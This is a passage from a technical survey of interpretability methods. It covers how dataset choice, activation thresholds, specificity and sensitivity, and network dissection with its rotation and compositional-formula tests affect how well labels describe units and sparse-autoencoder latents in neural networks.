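Such a unit might respond to both things, as the dog-and-car unit does. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated how well each unit's Pascal label fitted it on ADE20k, and vice versa. The score exceeded 0.04 in only seven cases, which they take as a sign that polysemantic units are not the explanation. However, on ADE20k, the Pascal labels "bus" and "airplane" score exactly 0 for all 13 of the relabelled units that have them, presumably because ADE20k calls these things "autobus" and "plane". The check may well have missed some units that respond to both concepts.

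The 2025 and 2026 tests of SAE latents instead check whether a latent that tracks a concept on one dataset still tracks it on another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Google's Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected latents on SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer. The best single latents were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD. The same latents did well on equations with or without unknown variables, but badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. A linear classifier trained on the layer's full activations reached about 90% on SQuAD and also transferred unevenly, so uneven transfer is not unique to SAEs.

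Other latents in an earlier layer did work on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the questions about celebrities' ages, but the search on SQuAD had not found them. "Answerable" may not be one concept. Whether a passage contains a date is a different question from whether the model has heard of a celebrity, and a latent that tracks only one of them could still be monosemantic.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) avoids this difficulty by keeping the meaning fixed and changing only its form. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Karne first measured which latents of Gemma 3 fired at the end of each text. The sets of active latents had a mean IoU of 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for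 unrelated sentences. Many latents therefore respond to something preserved in translation, which is evidence against their meanings being purely products of one dataset.

Karne then selected latents that fired on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had a Neuronpedia label describing a topic, such as "political leaders". The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which such a latent fails to fire on another version of the same sentence.

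| Version of the sentence | Miss rate, layer 16 | Miss rate, layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Latents were included only if they fired in both English and Russian. This favours those two languages, so Karne describes the gaps between languages as upper bounds. The bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets. In layer 53, latents missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin letters, a difference that meaning cannot explain. Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training, which fits the pattern but is untested.

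These labels are less wrong than the descriptions of neuron 221. If a latent labeled "political leaders" misses some Serbian sentences, the label is still roughly right, but the latent responds to fewer cases than a reader would assume. Neither Heindrich and colleagues nor Karne repeated the annotation experiment on latents with random directions for comparison, so their results don't show how often a latent's top examples would suggest unrelated themes in different corpora.

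### Controls

Testing a description on several corpora is the most direct safeguard, and it works best if researchers write the description from one corpus and check it separately on each of the others. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, which is sensible for describing the network's ordinary behaviour. An auditor who wants to know how a unit behaves on unusual inputs also needs such inputs. The check must also include examples of the described concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that SAE latents can correctly stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs and still be poor at detecting their concept.

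A second corpus can refute a description of a unit but can't show what the correct description is. The dog-and-car unit and neuron 221 both change their apparent meaning with the dataset, but the first has two triggers that a person can name, while the second may have none. Comparing units with random directions helps here, provided that both go through the same selection and the same annotators. If random directions yield equally convincing themes, the themes are evidence about the data and the procedure, not about the unit. Sets of random inputs show how often people find a pattern in inputs chosen by chance.

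Annotators should not know which sets come from units. Bolukbasi and colleagues hid this from their annotators, who did know which corpus they were reading and might have expected certain topics from it. Hiding the corpus is difficult when every sentence is a Quora question, but a larger sample is easier to arrange. A study would need about 80 sets of each kind, roughly three times as many as the BERT experiment had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between units at 80% and random directions at 60%.

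## Specificity and sensitivity across the activation range

A description can hold in every corpus and still fit only a unit's strongest activations. Measuring how well "dog" describes the dog-and-car unit requires counting two kinds of error, the images without dogs on which the unit fires and the images with dogs on which it doesn't. Both counts depend on the activation threshold used to define firing.

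### Two shares and a threshold

Let *f*(*x*) be the unit's activation on input *x*, *C* the set of inputs that contain the concept, and *t* a threshold. Then

specificity(*t*) = (number of inputs in *C* with *f*(*x*) > *t*) / (number of all inputs with *f*(*x*) > *t*)

sensitivity(*t*) = (number of inputs in *C* with *f*(*x*) > *t*) / (number of inputs in *C*)

For the concept "dog", the dog-and-car unit gives these values:

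| Threshold | Images above it | Dogs among them | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 120 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Raising the threshold can never increase sensitivity, because it can remove dogs from the unit's detections but never add any. Here it removes none, since all 120 dogs have an activation of 2.0. Specificity can rise or fall. For "dog" it rises to 1.00, while for "car" it rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and then falls to zero.

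Specificity within a band, calculated from only the inputs whose activations fall in it, can reveal a second trigger that a threshold can hide by pooling everything above it. Two-thirds of the images above 0.5 show dogs, but all 60 images in the band around 1 show cars. If specificity were calculated only above the threshold, the images without dogs could be mistaken for scattered errors.

Statisticians define "specificity" differently, as the share of inputs *without* the concept on which the unit does not fire. The dog-and-car unit does not fire on 9,420 of the 9,500 images without dogs, so its specificity for "dog" in this sense is 99.2%. A unit that fired on 80 of those images and on no images of dogs would also score 99.2%. This figure is almost always high when both the concept and the firings are rare, so interpretability researchers prefer the share of firings that are correct.

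That share has its own drawback because it depends on how common the concept is. Suppose dogs made up 0.5% of the 10,000 images instead of 5%, and the unit still fired on 24% of dogs and 0.84% of everything else. Its sensitivity would still be 0.24, but only 12 of about 96 firings would be on dogs, so its specificity would fall from 0.60 to about 0.13.

Looking at a unit's top *k* examples estimates its specificity only at a very high activation threshold. These examples give no information about sensitivity because they are selected by activation. Measuring sensitivity requires inputs chosen because they contain the concept, including those on which the unit does not activate.

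### Sampling the whole range

Bricken and colleagues introduced their eleven activation intervals to correct what they saw as a weakness of their earlier work, which had relied mainly on the examples that activated a unit most strongly and so could miss inputs that activated it more weakly. They drew the same number of examples from each interval and judged each interval separately against one overall hypothesis about the unit.

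On the dog-and-car unit, only three of eleven equal intervals between 0 and 2.0 contain any images. Ten images from each of those three would show ten dogs, ten cars and ten unrelated things, and a rater would almost certainly notice the cars. A random draw of ten firings would usually reveal the cars too, since it would contain three on average and none less than 3% of the time. But if a unit's weak firings greatly outnumber its strong ones, a random draw will contain hardly any strong ones, while sampling from each interval guarantees some.

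However, the sample no longer has the same proportions as the data. A third of the sampled images show dogs, although dogs account for 60% of firings. Multiplying each interval's result by that interval's share of all firings and adding the products recovers specificity, which here is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.60. Without this correction, an average over intervals measures how well the description fits a typical *level* of activation.

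### Counting firings or adding up activation

Even with the whole range sampled, one still has to decide how much a weak firing should matter. Specificity as defined above counts each firing once. The alternative is to weight each firing by its activation:

weighted specificity = (sum of *f*(*x*) over inputs in *C*) / (sum of *f*(*x*) over all inputs)

The dog-and-car unit's activations total 310, with 240 from dogs, 60 from cars and 10 from the scattered images. Its weighted specificity for "dog" is therefore 0.77 instead of 0.60. The scattered images make up 10% of firings but only 3% of total activation.

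Weighting firings by activation can greatly change a unit's measured specificity. Suppose a unit fires on 100 images of dogs at an activation of 10 and on 1,000 unrelated images at 0.1. Its specificity for "dog" is 9% if every firing counts equally and 91% if firings are weighted by activation.

Bricken and colleagues argue that large activations matter more because they have larger effects on the network's predictions. The argument is strong for the one-layer network they studied, where a latent's effect on the output scores is approximately proportional to its activation. For deeper networks, they acknowledge that it rests on conjecture and heuristic arguments. Weighting by activation suits someone who wants to know what a unit contributes to a network's output. But for someone who treats every firing as a detection, the 1,000 unrelated firings are false positives however weak they are,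 unless a higher threshold removes them.

### The Arabic-script latent

Counting errors over millions of tokens requires an automatic way to recognise the concept. Bricken and colleagues therefore chose latents whose concepts a short program could detect, and they say they picked these cases for ease of analysis. Their most detailed example is a latent that fires on Arabic script, the script used for Arabic, Farsi and Urdu.

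Their program gives each token a score, which they call a *proxy* for the concept. For a string *s* that ends with the token, the score is

log [*P*(*s* | Arabic) / *P*(*s*)] = log [*P*(Arabic | *s*) / *P*(Arabic)]

where the second form follows from Bayes's rule. They set *P*(Arabic | *s*) to 1 if all the characters of *s* belong to the blocks that Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, reserves for Arabic script, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any do not. If 0.13% of the text is Arabic, an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6 in natural logarithms and any other complete string about −16.4. Some tokens are only fragments of a character. For these, they used the share of the fragment's occurrences that are in Arabic script. Because the latent may respond to earlier text as well, they took the highest score over several lengths of *s*.

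They then drew a histogram of the latent's activations and coloured each bar by the proxy's score. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, so the latent was about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on a non-Arabic one. The Arabic share rose with activation, from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. Arabic script accounted for most of the latent's total activation. Specificity in the statistician's sense would not have shown these differences, because it would exceed 99.9% for this latent at every threshold.

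The weak firings on other text have several possible sources. One is the proxy, which counts spaces and punctuation as non-Arabic even inside Arabic sentences, so some apparent errors are correct firings.

Another possibility, which Bricken and colleagues raise for latents in general, is that the SAE has learned a direction slightly off from the correct one. Suppose a latent's direction leans 10° towards an unrelated concept, and its activation is the input's component along that direction. An input containing the intended concept at strength 5 gives an activation of 4.9, and an input containing the unrelated one at strength 5 gives 0.9. The latent is then specific at high activations but responds to both concepts at low ones, unless the encoder's bias pushes the smaller value below zero.

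A second SAE supports this kind of explanation. Bricken and colleagues trained it on a network that differed from the first only in its random starting weights. It produced a very similar Arabic latent, with activations that had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first, but the second latent was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. If weak firings on other text were an inevitable part of how such networks represent Arabic, one would expect them equally in both latents.

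No neuron came close to either latent. Arabic appeared among the top 20 examples of only one neuron, and only once. The neuron whose activations best matched those of the first latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

The latent's sensitivity was weaker. In a random sample of text, it missed all five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. The tokeniser also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main latent typically fired only on the second, while a different latent fired on the first. A latent that fires on the second half of every split character has a sensitivity of 0.5 counted by token and 1 counted by character, so a reported sensitivity is hard to interpret without knowing which unit was counted.

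Bricken and colleagues summarised the agreement between latent and proxy as a correlation, which mixes the two kinds of error. They did the same for latents that fire on DNA sequences, on Hebrew script and on base64, an encoding that turns computer data into strings of letters, digits and two symbols. Their explanations for the disagreements differ from case to case:

| Latent | Correlation with proxy | Main explanation for disagreement |
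|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy rejects DNA written with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents cover some of the missed tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another latent may cover the first half of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a latent of their own |

If their explanation is right, the low figure for base64 is mostly due to a flawed proxy. For DNA, they read a sample of the cases where the latent and the proxy disagreed. In all but two, the latent had correctly indicated DNA that the proxy missed, for instance because of a space. A proxy needs this kind of check before its disagreements with a unit are treated as the unit's errors.

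### When weak activations resemble strong ones

Weak activations can be meaningful. In image networks, people have labelled examples by hand across a unit's activation range and found that it responds more weakly to things that resemble its main trigger or are associated with it.

Cammarata and colleagues, whose activation-weighted plot Bricken and colleagues adopted, studied units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. They classified images at different levels of activation, and *Curve Detectors* (2020) argues from the results that these units have no meaningful second function. Edges and angles activate them weakly, but the paper treats this as a natural extension of curve detection, since both partly match a curve. For images unrelated to curves, it claims only that any second function would have to be rare, which is the most a labelled sample can show. Even if all 100 images sampled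 from one band of activation are related to curves, up to about 3% of the images in that band could still be unrelated (at 95% confidence).

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in CLIP that fires for Donald Trump and, more weakly, for Mike Pence, his vice president. The weaker response is explained by Pence's association with Trump, not by visual similarity. If the neuron is labeled "Donald Trump", every firing on Pence is an error and lowers specificity, but the same firings are correct if the label is "Trump and his associates".

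The article adds that CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises and represents them with combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron's weak response to Pence is part of how the network represents Pence. This counts against dismissing weak activations in general, because an activation can be small compared with the unit's maximum and still carry information that the network needs about the input.

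A unit's theme can change gradually as its activation rises. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a unit in an auxiliary network, similar to an SAE, trained on the image model DINOv3. They used an image generator to produce pictures that activated the unit to different degrees. At low activations, the pictures showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no visible ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would call it a tennis-ball unit and miss its weaker response to court-like surfaces.

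"Tennis" covers both ends of this range, so the unit may well be monosemantic at that level of detail, unlike the dog-and-car unit. But this is one unit, chosen as an illustration, and the pictures are synthetic images that a generator produced to activate the unit more strongly. Nobody counted how often real photographs at each activation level contain a court or a ball.

The same work criticises hard thresholds. When high activations are rare, most inputs above a threshold lie only just above it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples and alter the apparent theme. The proposed remedy keeps every image *x* but changes its probability from *p*(*x*) to one proportional to

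*p*(*x*) exp(β*f*(*x*))

A larger β favours stronger activations, and the mix of images changes smoothly with β. This avoids the sharp cut-off but would not reveal the second trigger of the dog-and-car unit. At β = 3, dogs that activate the unit make up 81% of the reweighted dataset, while cars that activate it make up only 2%. The share of these cars stays below 3% at every β, because images that don't activate the unit outweigh them at low β and dogs outweigh them at high β. Sampling by interval is still the better way to look for a trigger in the middle of the range.

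### Testing sensitivity with generated text

A program can recognise Arabic script, but it can't easily recognise harmful requests or stories about regret, and most latents have concepts of that kind. One could search for the concept using a written description of the latent, but then a low score might be the fault of the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid descriptions altogether. Their test has four steps:

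1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 snippets that activate the latent. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a random draw that favours higher activations. Each includes ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
2. Show the snippets to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask it for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the original model.
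4. Take the share of the ten texts on which the latent fires as its sensitivity.

In the illustration, the snippets mention watermelons in various contexts, and one of the new texts describes a watermelon-eating competition at a birthday party. A good watermelon latent should fire on that text.

They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 were suitable. The others fired too rarely to yield 15 snippets, or stopped firing on their own snippets once the surrounding text was removed. Most of the 2,061 scored well on sensitivity, but some scored poorly despite a high explanation score, which measures how well a language model can predict a latent's firings from a written description. Of the 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, including 23 with at most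 0.2. Across all the suitable latents, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 could have scored low by chance. If the texts are independent, a latent that fires on 70% of suitable texts has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less is below 0.2%, so the scores of the 23 are much harder to attribute to chance. These 23 are 1.7% of the well-explained latents, so very low sensitivity does occur in this group, but it is uncommon.

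A latent's failure to activate on a generated text is evidence of low sensitivity only if the text matches the latent's snippets. To check this, Tian and colleagues asked annotators to compare single texts with a latent's snippets, without telling them where the texts came from. They used only latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latents as "indistinguishable" from the snippets, compared with 83% of 24 texts that had activated them. They rated all 16 texts written for some other latent as weakly related or unrelated. The samples are too small to show that generated texts are exactly as good as real ones, but bad generation doesn't explain most of the failures. The language model didn't simply copy the snippets either, since a generated text and a snippet shared a run of five or more tokens in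 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two snippets.

Human raters can't rule out that a latent responds to a narrow property that all its snippets share and that nobody has noticed. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on some base64 strings and not on others, with no obvious rule. When they decoded the strings, they saw that it fired preferentially on those that encoded ordinary text. A language model asked for similar strings would probably write random-looking ones, which a rater couldn't distinguish from the snippets. The latent would then score badly on sensitivity even though it was detecting its own concept accurately.

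Tian and colleagues also found that larger SAEs have less sensitive latents. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The trend appeared in seven types of SAE and persisted when they accounted for how often latents fire. They excluded 51% of latents from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest. But the excluded latents were mainly rare ones and ones that need more context, so those that remained in the largest SAEs should have been comparatively easy cases.

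### Why a unit misses part of its concept

The Arabic latent's missed prefixes, the silent watermelon-type latents and the 380 undetected dogs may have different causes. Low sensitivity can come from a poor label, from the way the network or SAE divides a concept among units, or from a flaw in the unit itself.

Sensitivity can be low because the label is too broad. Suppose the 120 dogs that activate the dog-and-car unit are all spaniels, and the dataset contains no other spaniels. Then the unit's sensitivity is 0.24 for "dog" but 1.00 for the more precise label "spaniel". In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding automatically written descriptions to the language model's prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general.

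In other cases the label is reasonable, but several units share the concept. In Bricken and colleagues' SAE with 512 latents, a single latent seemed to fire on all base64 text. In the SAE with 4,096, three latents fired on this text, one preferentially on letters, one on digits, and one on encoded text. The split between letters and digits reflects a regularity in tokenisation. The tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a digit can't follow a single-digit token, and the digit latent accordingly gives digits less support as the next token. Each of the three latents is less sensitive to "base64" than the original one was, but together they describe the text in more detail.

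SAE training can also leave gaps in a general latent. Tian and colleagues point to *absorption*, which Chanin and co-workers described in 2024. A latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a latent for algebra already covers it. The sparsity penalty explains why. Let *m* and *a* be perpendicular unit vectors, and let a text on algebra produce the vector *m* + *a*. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two activations of 1, which add up to 2. If the algebra latent points along (*m* + *a*)/√2 instead, that latent alone reconstructs the vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is lower and the reconstruction is just as good, so training favours a mathematics latent that doesn't activate on algebra. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that SAEs with more latents active at once have higher average sensitivity.

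One can distinguish a concept shared among several units from a faulty unit by checking whether other units fire on the missed inputs, as Bricken and colleagues did for "al-". Those other units must themselves be specific to the concept. A unit that fires on every image would fire on all 380 missed dogs, but that would not be evidence that the network divides dogs among several units.

If no narrower label fits the unit and no other specific unit detects the examples it misses, the unit is an unreliable detector of its concept. It could still be monosemantic, since a unit that misses some dogs may respond only to dogs. This is why Bricken and colleagues consider specificity more important than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity.

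However, the reason a unit stays inactive matters little to anyone who wants to use it alone as a monitor. Tian and colleagues give the example of a latent for harmful requests, which one might hope would activate on all of them. Dogs appear in 3.9% of the images that don't activate the dog-and-car unit, compared with 5% of the whole dataset, so the unit's inactivity is almost no evidence that an image contains no dog.

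## Network dissection: matching units to labelled concepts

Measuring a unit's specificity for Arabic script requires a program that recognises Arabic script, and someone has to pick that concept in advance. Network dissection avoids this choice by comparing each unit with every labelled concept in a dataset. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for convolutional image networks, and Ramaswamy and colleagues applied it to ADE20k and Pascal. The method gives each unit a name and a score, and each layer a count of the concepts its units match.

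### The algorithm

The labels come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections. Objects, object parts and materials are mostly labelled pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program also gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. Labels can overlap, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues kept only the 1,197 concepts with at least ten images.

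For a channel *k*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold *T*ₖ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the label outlines, interpolating between neighbouring values.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged activation is at least *T*ₖ. For image *x*, call this set *M*ₖ(*x*).
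5. For each concept *c*, with labelled pixels *L*꜀(*x*), compute the IoU over the whole dataset:

   IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σₓ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σₓ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

6. Give the channel the label with the highest IoU, and call it a *detector* for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

The score is calculated by summing over all images before dividing, so a large dog counts for more than a small one. Because the five collections label different things, the sums for a texture include only images that have some texture label, and likewise for the other categories. Bau and colleagues score a layer by its number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts for which it has at least one detector, so ten airplane units add only one to the count.

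The dog-and-car unit has no pixel labels, but the same formula works on whole images. The unit fires on 200 images, 500 images show dogs, and 120 are in both groups, so the IoU for "dog" is 120/(200 + 500 − 120) = 120/580, or about 0.21. For "car" it is 60/640, or about 0.09. Both values exceed 0.04, but the method would report only "dog".

### How people rated the labels

Bau and colleagues checked network dissection's labels for the units of an AlexNet they had trained to classify scenes. For each unit, raters on a crowdsourcing site saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had looked at the same units in an earlier study. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, numbered from conv1, nearest the image, to conv5.

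| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human descriptions that fitted | Dissection labels that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only units for which raters had already accepted a human description. This selection favours the human descriptions, although a second group of raters supplied the final figures. The 71% is therefore a share of those units rather than of the whole layer, and corresponds to about 138 of the 256 units in conv5.

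*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, breaks the results down by type of concept. In conv5, the dissection labels did slightly better than people's descriptions for scenes (86% against 81%) but far worse for textures (39% against 96%). Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden's colours and textures, which describe only a minority of that layer's units well.

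Like other checks on top examples, this one confirms a label for strong activations alone.

### Rotating the axes

Naming individual units makes sense only if they are more interpretable than arbitrary directions in the same space. In 2013, Szegedy and co-workers concluded that random linear combinations of high-level units are just as interpretable as the units themselves.

Bau and colleagues tested whether the 256 units of conv5 are more interpretable than other directions in the layer's activation space. They multiplied the layer's activation vector *f*(*x*) by a random rotation matrix *Q*, which leaves all lengths and angles unchanged, and then dissected the coordinates of *Qf*(*x*) as if they were units. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones, with weights typically about 1/16 in magnitude. If every direction were equally interpretable, the rotation would change which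 concepts appeared but not how many.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased.

The rotation does not remove any information. If *g* is the rest of the network and *r* = *Qf*(*x*), then *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*) is exactly the original output, because *Q*ᵀ undoes the rotation. The longer version by Zhou and colleagues also tests this in practice by retraining AlexNet's later layers on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one for scenes and one for objects. The number of detectors fell in both, but less in the object network, which had fewer to begin with.

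This is good evidence that the units of these layers are more interpretable than random directions, at least with Broden's concepts. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the count depends on a cutoff. A unit whose IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.03 would drop out of the count, so 80% fewer detectors does not necessarily mean that the matches are 80% worse. The test also does not show that units are the best directions. The directions that an SAE learns are not random, and they might match the concepts better than the units do.

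The conflict with the 2013 claim may be partly due to how directions are judged. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction for heads. Its top image patches look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than the best unit's. Someone who looked only at top examples could easily rate the two as equal, as the annotators in the BERT experiment did with neurons and random directions.

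### Layers without an activation function

The result of the rotation test depends on the type of layer. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace this to the activation function σ. They ask for which invertible matrices *A* there is another matrix *B* such that

σ(*Ax*) = *B*σ(*x*) for every *x*.

When such a *B* exists, one can apply *A* to a layer's incoming weights and cancel its effect in the next layer's weights, so the network computes the same function with different internal coordinates. Without an activation function, every invertible *A* qualifies, including every rotation, so the network's function gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. With a ReLU, only matrices that reorder the units and multiply them by positive numbers qualify.

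A small example shows why a rotation fails. The ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −3) into (1, 0). Rotating the vectors by 45° first gives (1.41, 0) and (2.83, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0). No matrix *B* can map (1, 0) to both of these results.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each block of layers, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as before. The number stayed about the same in a version trained without that ReLU, and rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at this point.

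The two networks without the activation function had far fewer interpretable units even before rotation, as expected if their coordinates were already close to arbitrary directions. The results therefore do not show that rotation preserves good detectors in such layers, since there were few to preserve. This account predicts no change under rotation, so it does not explain the rise in ConvNeXt. The experiment also compared only one network of each type, and ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in other ways.

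Bau and colleagues had seen a possible sign of the same effect with *batch normalisation*, which rescales activations during training. AlexNet was slightly more accurate with it (50.5% against 50.0%) but had considerably fewer detectors. They guessed that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Before interpreting individual units, it helps to check whether an activation function acts on the layer's coordinates.

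### What the cutoff requires

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the network dissection scores unimpressive. Bau and colleagues do not explain their IoU cutoff of 0.04, and even the best units they show reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane". Freiesleben also objects that overlap does not show what a unit does in the network, which needs to be tested by ablation.

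Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't justify calling a unit with an IoU of 0.05 a "detector".

How demanding the cutoff is depends on the size of the concept. Because of the way the threshold is set, a unit's marked region covers about 0.5% of the total image area. Suppose a concept covers a share *p* of that area, and a share *s* of the marked region lies on the concept, so that *s* is the unit's specificity. Then

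IoU = 0.005*s* / (0.005 + *p* − 0.005*s*)

If *p* is 0.5% or more, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/*p*, even for a perfectly specific unit.

| Share of image area that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Specificity needed for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

These values are approximate because the sums leave out images without labels of the relevant category, but they show that the cutoff is very lenient for some concepts and nearly impossible to reach for others. Eleven colour names share all the pixels, so the average colour covers about 9% of the area. A unit that marked only pixels of a colour that size would reach an IoU of at most about 0.055 and would barely count as a detector.

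By the same formula, if a unit's marked region had no relation to a concept, *s* would equal *p*, and the IoU would be at most 0.005, however common the concept was. The cutoff is eight times that chance level. However, each unit's label is the best of 1,197 candidates, and the best of many chance matches will have a higher IoU than a typical one. Random directions that go through the same search are a fairer comparison, and the rotated conv5 still had a fifth as many unique detectors as the original.

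Freiesleben is therefore right that a unit can pass the cutoff without being a good detector. A good detector can also have a low IoU, because the top-0.5% threshold limits how high the score can go for any large concept.

Counting unique detectors also favours wider layers, which have more chances to match a concept. Bau and colleagues found many more detectors when they widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units, but few new concepts when they widened it further to 2,048. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first by number of unique detectors, but VGG comes first when they divide by the number of units.

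### Missing concepts

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can score badly just because its concept is not in Broden. This matters little for the rotation test, which uses the same concepts for the original and the rotated layer, but it matters more for comparisons between networks. Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on scenes than in networks trained on objects, and they attribute this to the many objects that a scene contains. But Broden takes all its scene labels and many of its object labels from a collection of scene photographs, so its vocabulary may also suit scene networks better.

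A label can also be misleading because the right concept is missing from the dataset. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a unit that network dissection labels "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Broden has labels for many kinds of sports field but none that covers them all.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

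Mu and Andreas address this by searching for logical formulas instead of single labels. Trying every formula would take too long, so they use a *beam search*:

1. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of these with every other concept, using AND, OR or NOT.
3. Compute the IoU of the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

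For the bullring unit, a formula with three concepts raised the IoU to 0.12, and one with ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields. Across the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

Some of this increase is automatic. Raising the maximum length keeps all the shorter formulas in the search, so the best score can never fall. Scores for random directions would rise too, and running the same search on them would show how much of the gain is specific to units.

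Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for a random sample of 128 units. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic. Among the meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 had formulas that looked incoherent but shared a visual theme. They interpret one of these units, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", as a detector of vertical rails, another concept that Broden lacks. The remaining 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

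The vertical-rails unit and a polysemantic unit both have formulas of the form "A OR B OR C", so the split between 69% and 31% depends on the readers' judgement of which concepts belong together.

The search can also miss a second trigger. For the dog-and-car unit, the formula "dog OR car" covers 180 of the 200 firings, which raises specificity from 0.60 to 0.90, but it also adds 440 images of cars on which the unit does not fire. The union grows to 1,020 images, and the IoU falls from about 0.21 to 180/1,020, or about 0.18. A search that maximises IoU would therefore keep "dog" and leave out "car". For "dog OR car" to have the higher IoU, the unit would have to fire on at least 83 of the 500 cars instead of 60. In general, adding a concept with OR raises the IoU only if the unit fires on enough of the concept's examples, so the method is biased against triggers that a unit detects with low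 sensitivity.

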